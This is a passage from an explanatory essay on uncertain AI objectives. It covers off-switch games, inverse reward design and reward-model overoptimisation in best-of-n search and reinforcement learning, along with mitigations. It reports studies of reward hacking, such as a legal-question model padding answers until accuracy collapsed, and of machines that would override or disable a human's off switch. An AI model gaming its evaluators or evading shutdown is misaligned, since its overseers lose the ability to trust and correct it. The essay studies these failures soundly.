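
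Russell uses "know" loosely here. A person can act on her preferences without being able to state them, just as people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule.

The machine starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates it after each thing the person does:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\;\pi^{H}(a \mid s, \theta)$$

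Here $b$ is the machine's belief, $a$ is the person's action, $s$ is the situation, and $\pi^{H}$ is the *human model*, which gives the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would do $a$. If the robot starts out 50% sure that she wants coffee, and under its human model coffee drinkers reach for the large mug 80% of the time and tea drinkers 20%, then seeing her reach for it raises the probability of coffee to 80%.

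Because the person and the robot share the same reward, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. She might show it where she keeps the spare coffee, which she wouldn't bother doing if she were making a cup alone.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the switch.

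Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to the person and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average.

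If she errs one time in ten, she allows a good action 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 4.6$, so it is still the best choice. But if the machine is certain that the action is good, deferring can only lower the expected value, because she might block the action by mistake.

| Machine's belief | Person's judgement | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
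|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be good | Always correct | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% likely to be good | Wrong one time in ten | −2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Certain to be good | Wrong one time in ten | 10 | 0 | 9 |

With these payoffs and this error rate, deferring is best when the machine estimates a chance between about 18% and 95% that the action is good. Below that range it does better to switch itself off, and above it to act without asking.

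Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a machine never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain of the payoff has no reason to defer unless the person never errs. The result also depends on the person's choice carrying information. If she chose by tossing a coin, deferring in the first example would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off.

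"The Off-Switch Game" argues that a machine should not always defer to people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a machine as uncertain as they like, because a machine that knows too little about what people want can't choose anything useful to propose. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grew as the machine had more actions to choose from.

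Their calculations for fallible people assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also modelled a person with limited rationality, and again found that a machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

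Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their model, in which the switch is the machine's only source of information about the person. If the machine could learn about the person another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### Reading a written objective in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) covers a case that the off-switch game leaves out, in which somebody has already written the objective. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to cross open ground to a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives into it.

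*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's formula as a statement about how to behave in the places she had in mind. The key assumption is that she is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward she wrote, $r^*$ is what she really wants, $V$ is how good the resulting behaviour is by the standard of $r^*$ in the environment she designed for, and $\beta$ measures how skilled a designer she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde r$ to $r^*$.

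That environment had no lava, so a goal that ignores lava and a goal that penalises it would have led to the same behaviour. Her formula is therefore no evidence for one over the other, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points, each step subtracts 1, and the robot can take four steps across the lava or eight around it. If lava is harmless, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 2. If crossing lava subtracts 100, the direct route scores −94. Even if the robot thinks that penalty has only a 5% chance of being real, the direct route's expected score is 1, which is lower than the detour's 2, so the robot goes around.

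In tests on simulated terrain of this kind, robots that combined the method with cautious planning avoided the lava and did substantially better than robots that took the reward literally. The researchers also tested a case in which two sensors that had always agreed during design disagreed about whether a square was grass or the target. The literal robot relied on the sensor that the reward happened to use, while the cautious robot headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

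Designers can also give the robot more evidence about what they want. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, without having to make them consistent, and the robot looks for a single goal that would explain them all.

Inverse reward design helps when an objective omits a case, such as the 200 bouillon cubes that no nutritionist had imagined anyone eating in a day. It helps much less when the objective is wrong in situations its author did consider. OpenAI's labellers rewarded copied summaries during training, on the kind of text the model was meant to summarise. A machine designed to assume that the reward worked well on that text would infer that people wanted copying.

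### Assistance games at scale

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny worlds, mostly with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Both players get +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

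The researchers also trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Early in training, it usually guessed wrong about where to put blocks and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the rewards and the training, it built only about 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to look ahead and pick an action. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, roughly as companies do in an early stage of training chatbots, built about 3% and saved the person almost no work.

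The researchers then recruited 16 people. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others that were wrong for the same reason.

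This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully without being told the goal. It is weaker evidence that a machine can do so when nobody can write the goal down, because the researchers had the plan of every house during training and scored the assistant against it.

They suggest extending the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes this kind of training, with tasks extracted from real conversations and judges that see the user's intent, which is hidden from the assistant. The judge then serves as the evaluator, and AlphaEvolve's guard puzzle showed how easily a search can exploit language models in that role.

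*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language model should ask a question. The system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better it could do with them. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

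The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where the user has unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the current user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked for clarification less when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models mostly did not adapt this way, and asked very few questions when set to think for longer. All the users were simulated, though, and the researchers call tests with real people an important next step.

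*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times while the person's preferences vary. With ten possible preferences and ten actions each, there are already $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies, so the best pair is hard to find. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In the long run, the person and assistant obtain at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

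The guarantee assumes that the assistant sees the true payoff after every round, information that is missing when a proxy is wrong. It also assumes that the person's preferences don't change in response to what has happened in the game, so it would not cover a news feed that changes what its readers want.

### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The main objection to Russell's approach is that a machine can't infer what somebody wants from what she does without some account of how wants lead to actions, and that account may be false. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational might conclude that she wanted to lose. Watching more games wouldn't necessarily correct this mistake, since a bad player who wants to win can make the same moves as a good player who wants to lose. Russell says in BBC Science Focus'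 *How to make AI that works, for us* that "we are mostly in the dark at present" about how people actually make decisions.

A small error in the machine's model of a person can change whether it defers to her. In the off-switch example, suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to the action being good. Acting is then worth 7, and deferring to someone who errs one time in ten is worth 7.9, so the machine defers. If it wrongly estimates that she errs one time in five, deferring appears to be worth 6.8, and it overrides her.

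A machine can also become too sure because people repeat their mistakes. Say it starts out 60% confident that a kind of action is right, and assumes the person is wrong one time in ten. If she approves that kind of action twice and the machine treats the approvals as independent, its confidence rises to 93% and then to 99%, past the point where it stops asking. But if she approved both for the same bad reason, the second approval gave it no new evidence. OpenAI's labellers, some of whom apparently just looked for copied text, could have approved thousands of summaries this way.

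The original problem therefore recurs with the human model. The machine optimises the objective it infers through that model, and nothing in the optimisation can show that the model is wrong, so somebody still has to check it against real people.

One reply is to learn the human model from data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build houses. Two of them assumed that people act almost perfectly to get what they want. These two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%, and the assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined some planning with imitation of recorded human play. The recordings came from five people over 18 sessions, so fairly little data was enough, at least for building houses.

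Conversation may be harder to imitate. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that chatbots prompted to act as users do it poorly, and that assistants performed worse when they talked instead to a model trained on real users' messages. REVOIR's results may therefore be somewhat optimistic, because prompted language models played its users.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if a robot's model of a person is too simple, the person can be left unable to correct the robot at all. This answers the worry that a more elaborate human model only gives the machine more ways to be wrong. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

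The robot assumes that the person acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants A would then always place her block at the side, and someone who wants B would do so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A is $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is 25%, the robot's probability that the person wants A is only 40%. It still expects B, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put their own block on top instead, that would have been even stronger evidence for B. Whenever $b$ is below a third, a person who wants A has no move that will get it.

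A robot with a richer model of the person assumes she knows it is watching. If she wanted B, she could have made that clear by placing her block on top, so a block at the side must mean she wants A. In the ideal case, the robot reaches this conclusion whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

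Their example supports this, but the richer model has a drawback too. Someone who wants B and gives no thought to the robot will place her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. She can fix this by learning which move to make, whereas nothing she learned would help her with the simpler robot. The proof covers only games in which every goal has a distinct signal and signalling has no downside for the person, and many real requests don't meet both conditions.

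Russell's own, more practical reply is that machines can learn about people from an enormous record of books and films, and that companies have strong reasons to make sure they learn correctly. If one household robot cooked the family cat for dinner, he writes, the whole industry would be out of business. This is the same as Garfinkel's argument about customers, and it too works best for visible failures.

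Even a perfect model of one person's preferences would not settle whose preferences count. In Russell's example, published in BBC Science Focus, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot for dinner. The robot tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Preferences also change over time, and it might be easier for a machine to change them than to satisfy them. Russell suggests requiring the machine to serve the preferences the person had originally. That removes the incentive to change them, but it would also commit the machine to preferences the person may have outgrown for good reasons.

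### Trials before deployment

People can also treat an objective as uncertain without building the uncertainty into the machine. In 2019 Groth, Nitzberg and Russell published an article in *Wired* titled "AI algorithms need FDA-style drug trials". The FDA is the US agency that decides whether a new drug may go on sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites the article as the source for Russell's claim about social media.

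The comparison with drugs suggests that the company can optimise whatever it likes, while somebody else tests the result on the outcome that matters before most people are exposed to it. For a news feed, a trial might randomly assign some volunteers to the new algorithm and others to a plain list of recent posts, and measure sleep, mood or political views after six months. The trial would not use clicks as an outcome, because the algorithm already optimises them.

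A trial of this kind requires agreement on what to measure, but not a theory of how clicks reveal preferences. The measurements are also proxies, though safer ones than clicks as long as nobody has optimised the algorithm to score well on them. That protection weakens if a company can keep running trials until a version passes.

Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If an algorithm seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial that gave it to 3,000 people would have about a 74% chance of including no such case. In a service with a billion users, the same algorithm would seriously harm 100,000 people. Software also changes much faster than drugs. A company that updates its feed every week could not repeat a six-month trial for each version, so a regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to need a new trial.

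Russell thinks that companies may accept rigorous standards early on, because one firm's failure could damage its entire industry. He is less hopeful about enforcement, because anyone who wants to release a dangerous system can ignore the rules. People who write malicious software already do this, and he doesn't find the record of fighting them encouraging.

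## What stronger search does to a flawed objective

Trials take months, and a machine that treats its objective as uncertain still depends on a model of people that may be wrong. So many flawed objectives will go into use anyway, and optimisers will keep getting better at pursuing them. Whether stronger search helps or harms depends on what is wrong with the objective. It can still improve results, though they will fall short of what a perfect objective would yield. It can also make results worse, as the five-step argument implies when it treats every advance in search as extra pressure on an objective nobody has checked.

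### Hiring by test score

Suppose a firm gives an online test to $n$ applicants and hires whoever scores highest. The test score is a proxy for how well the person will do the job. This method is called *best-of-n*. AI developers use it too, by generating $n$ answers to a question with a language model, scoring each one with an evaluator and keeping the top one.

Let $S$ be an applicant's score and $V$ their later performance, both measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

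$$V = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is independent of $S$ and stands for everything about performance that the test misses. Picking the highest $S$ does nothing to $\varepsilon$, which averages zero among winners just as it does among everyone else. The expected performance of the person hired is therefore $r\,m_n$, where $m_n$ is the expected highest score among $n$ applicants.

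| Applicants | Expected top score | Expected performance, r = 0.4 | Expected performance, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 2.31 |

In this model more search always helps, though by less and less. With a correlation of 0.4, testing 10,000 people instead of 100 raises expected performance from 1.00 to 1.54. A better test with a correlation of 0.6 gets almost as far with 100 people. (Drug researchers call this correlation *predictive validity*.)

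The score does overstate performance by more as the search grows. The winner among 100 applicants scores 2.51 and performs at 1.00, while the winner among 10,000 scores 3.85 and performs at 1.54. A manager who took the scores at face value would be more disappointed by the second hire, even though that hire performs better.

### One cheat in ten thousand

Now suppose that one applicant in 10,000 has bought the answers. This person always gets the top score and turns out to be a fraud, with a performance of −5. For everyone else the correlation is 0.5. If $q = 0.9999^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ applicants is a cheat, the expected performance of the person hired is

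$$q \times 0.5\,m_n - 5(1-q)$$

| Applicants | Chance of hiring a cheat | Expected performance without cheats | Expected performance with cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.62 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.93 | −2.45 |

Performance peaks at about 1.25, with roughly 250 applicants, and then falls. By 10,000 the firm would do much better to hire at random.

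An ordinary check of the test would probably miss this. If the firm gave the test to 1,000 random people and later measured how they performed, the group would have a 90% chance of containing no cheats. The firm would correctly conclude that the correlation was about 0.5. But a correlation mostly describes typical candidates, not the very unusual one that a strong search picks.

An error that raises every score by the same amount does no harm. If the marker adds ten points to every test, the firm hires the same person. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a language model evaluator with this kind of error still ranks answers perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true values. But if a bug reverses the sign of the score, as in OpenAI's run that produced obscene text, the correlation between the score and the true value is −1, and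 every increase in search makes the result worse.

The effect of stronger search depends much more on whether the evaluator's errors push bad candidates to the top of the ranking than on the average size of those errors.

### Goodhart's law

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general idea is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of such failures into four types.

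*Regressional* Goodhart is the test without cheats, where the score is partly luck and choosing the top score means choosing some luck. If the score is true quality plus independent normal noise, both with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If noise varies as much as quality does, someone who scores two points above the mean is on average one point above it in quality. On its own, this kind of error makes search less productive but never harmful.

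*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds among ordinary candidates breaks down among extreme ones. Longer answers may be better in all the examples an evaluator learned from, so it learns to reward length, and a strong search then finds answers far longer than any of those examples. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Wahi reports an apparent case from a working product, in which a prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

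The fourth type, *adversarial* Goodhart, occurs when somebody manipulates the proxy on purpose, as the applicant who bought the answers did.

The size of the rare errors also matters. Human height has a *light-tailed* distribution, so if two men's heights add up to an unusually large total, both are probably tall. Wealth is *heavy-tailed*, so if two people have a hundred billion dollars between them, one almost certainly has nearly all of it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a score equal to true value plus an independent error, and ask how the average true value of candidates scoring above a cut-off changes as the cut-off rises. It grows without limit if the error is light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, but falls back to the average of the whole population if the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not.

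Suppose a firm hires the applicant with the highest test score, and a computer glitch adds between a thousand and a million points to one test in a hundred, regardless of who took it. With ten applicants, there is probably no glitch and the firm hires someone good. With 10,000, about a hundred scores are glitched, and the firm hires whoever got the most extra points, who is on average no better or worse than an applicant picked at random.

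### Measuring how hard a search has pushed

The number of candidates measures search only for best-of-n. To compare it with reinforcement learning, researchers measure how far the optimised model has moved from the original one. If the original writes text $y$ with probability $\rho(y)$ and the optimised model writes it with probability $\pi(y)$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is

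$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It is about 0.6 in the earlier example of a model that went from writing a happy story half the time to 98% of the time. OpenAI's 2019 project kept the text close to ordinary language with a penalty equal to this divergence multiplied by a constant.

The divergence for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or a little less if candidates can tie, which is 3.6 for 100 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. The expected highest of $n$ normal scores grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the gain in the simple hiring model is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues also use the square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance.

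### OpenAI's curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the proxy score is still rising while the result on the intended goal falls. Doing this with people would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters to define what counted as a good answer. They had the gold model compare pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

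The gold score usually rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n would do best with about 150 candidates and lose its whole gain at about 24 million. The second formula peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

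The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on up to 60,000. It still fit the results, which is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it afterwards. They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional error and $\beta$ as mostly reflecting extremal error. Regressional error alone could not have produced the decline.

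Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores after optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. But a more capable language model did not exploit the proxy more. For models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation.

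These were GPT-3 models in only two sizes. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that can. Comparing a proxy with the gold model measures only the difference between two reward models. It doesn't measure errors made by the people who supply the labels, such as the OpenAI labellers who favoured copied text.

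The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results from these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

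### Other shapes

True quality can also follow patterns other than a rise and then a fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) order all the answers a model might give from lowest to highest proxy score, and ask whether true quality is rising or falling at each end.

| Quality at the low-scoring end | Quality at the high-scoring end | Quality of the chosen answer as n grows |
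|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Keeps improving |
| Rising | Falling | Improves, then gets worse |
| Falling | Rising | Gets worse, then improves |
| Falling | Falling | Gets worse from the start |

The theorem that the best-of-n curve turns at most once, for any true reward that is bounded and not negative, is too general. It holds if quality itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises, but not otherwise. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy score is between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then gives a correct answer 31% of the time with one candidate, 35% with two, 12% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A developer who saw the drop at ten and stopped there would miss the higher rate at a hundred.

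Real evaluators are probably rarely that erratic. Still, a measured peak is good evidence about the range tested, but weaker evidence about anything beyond it.

### How many comparisons a search needs

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the result depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They prove that if true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the improvement over the original model can never exceed

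$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons between two answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any other answer. Even someone who knew the exact value of every answer in the data could do no better than pick the best relevant one, so the limit is again the expected maximum of some number of normal draws.

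Because the formula takes the smaller of the two quantities, more search stops helping once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$. For best-of-n, $K$ is roughly $\log n$, so there is no benefit in drawing many more candidates than there are relevant comparisons. A firm that makes its search a hundred times larger would need about a hundred times as many human judgements to get the full benefit. This is a fairly exact version of the worry that search outruns checking, although the formula predicts that gains level off rather than that results collapse. Aouad and colleagues add that searching past that point risks overoptimisation.

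They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that result alone doesn't show which formula is right. Results for the two larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. Because growth is this slow, even a modest gain takes far more feedback. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%.

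### Answers that sound like a lawyer's

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on the amount of legal jargon and the number of citations and words, not on whether the answer was right, so it had almost no connection to the goal. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7.

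On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, the same as guessing, to 7.2%. The simple hiring model does not predict this drop, because choosing by a score that has no correlation with quality should leave quality unchanged.

The researchers had asked the model to end each response with the line "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and had limited responses to 256 tokens (word fragments). The reward for length kept rising past that limit, so the model's responses grew to fill it, and most no longer reached the final line. The share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the 35 or so that still had one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training. That sample is too small to show that the model's legal reasoning survived, and on a smaller test set the same figure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct answer out of five.

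Sahoo and Shenk used one model and one training run, and they can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself. But the way the damage happened is probably common. Space was limited, so extra length left less room for a final answer, and only length earned any reward. A harmless-looking objective can cause this kind of damage whenever it uses up something the real goal also needs.

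The collapse would also have been easy to overlook, because the score the researchers logged during training barely changed. That score was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both score about zero.

### Searching less

If a flawed objective does its damage late in a search, stopping early can limit the harm, but somebody has to measure the true result at least now and then to know when to stop. The firm with the online test should stop at about 250 applicants, or at about 35 if cheats were ten times as common, so it has to know how common cheats are and how much harm they do. Early stopping also helps only if the result improves at first. In the legal experiment, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was already falling at the first few checks, from 50% at step 15 of 476 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

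A penalty on KL divergence, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 project, is based on the assumption that the evaluator is reliable on text the original model might plausibly write and less reliable on text further from that. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty worked like early stopping, ending the search sooner without improving the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

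Kwa and colleagues show how the assumption can fail. Suppose the original model writes a particular string of gibberish once in a billion answers, and the evaluator mistakenly gives it 1,000 points when ordinary answers get about zero. A model that writes the gibberish 1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged gains 10 points on average. Its divergence from the original is only about 0.15, a quarter of that of the model that learned to write happy stories. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any average score you like with a divergence as small as you like, while its true quality stays about the same as the original's.

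They then looked for such errors in two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. When they searched deliberately for text that one of the models overrated, the best they found was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by about 0.02. This failure is therefore proven to be possible, but it wasn't a concern with those two models. The researchers warn that errors in future rewards could be heavy-tailed, since many real-world quantities are.

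Capping the reward prevents this failure, since no answer can then be worth 1,000 points, but it doesn't prevent others. Sahoo and Shenk capped each part of their reward at three standard deviations and also used a KL penalty, but accuracy still collapsed.

Another option is to stop from time to time and train a new proxy on fresh judgements of what the model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculate that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same each time, dividing a search of length $d$ into $k$ such stages adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final result. The gain comes entirely from reducing the extremal part of the error, so luck in the scores remains as much of a problem as before.

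### Choosing less greedily

One can also keep searching but choose at random from the top few per cent of candidates, which is called *quantilisation*. If the firm tests 10,000 applicants and hires one of the top 100 at random, it has about a 1% chance of hiring a cheat, compared with 63% if it hires the top scorer. Expected performance rises from −2.45 to 1.27. That is slightly better than the best the firm could do by limiting the number of applicants, and testing more people no longer lowers expected performance.

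This works because a random choice from the top 1% makes any given candidate at most 100 times as likely as before, so a very rare candidate stays fairly rare. But somebody has to choose the percentage, and a 1% chance of hiring a cheat is tolerable only if a cheat isn't catastrophic. If hiring a cheat had a value of −1,000, the expected result would be about −9.

*Soft best-of-n* also uses chance, but favours higher scores. It draws $n$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. With $\lambda = 1$ and two candidates that score 3 and 4, it picks the higher one 73% of the time. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the scores. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting. In one of their tests, the proxy was exactly right for 95% of a pool of 60,000 answers and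 misleading for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned selection achieved roughly 10% more true reward than always picking the top-scoring candidate.

HedgeTune needs the true rewards for a sample of answers, but only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger and more expensive model to supply them. That model then becomes the proxy that nobody has checked.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that the results of ordinary best-of-n can get worse as the number of candidates grows, and describes a selection rule whose results don't. The rule penalises answers that it would have to make much more common than they were in the original model. It replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows far faster when an answer's probability rises a lot. For the model that writes gibberish 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.15 and the chi-squared divergence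 is about 100,000. The guarantee depends on how often the original model already writes good answers and on the evaluator's average squared error on that model's answers, so the rule will still choose badly if the evaluator is wrong about ordinary answers.

### Asking several evaluators

A firm could instead set several different tests, so that nobody wins by exploiting the flaws of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example of this approach with language models. The approach assumes that different evaluators make different mistakes.

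Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much depends on that. If $J$ evaluators each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging five evaluators with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single evaluator's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to 60%, and adding more can't cut it below 50%. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four AI judges were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones.

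Disagreement among the judges is a warning sign only for errors they don't share, and averaging already reduces those. If all the judges score copied text highly, they will agree on a copied summary.

Afrin and Shihab also had five AI judges score 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. The attempts came from a very small model, and only about 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Averaging all five judges rather than using one raised the share of correct choices by about three percentage points, and clearly reduced how far the winning score exceeded the answer's actual quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores did reliably better than a plain average.

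They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Detecting such an error requires comparing the scores with an outside measure of quality. If that measure is noisy, its noise looks exactly like an error shared by every judge.

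## What happened in drug discovery when screening became cheap

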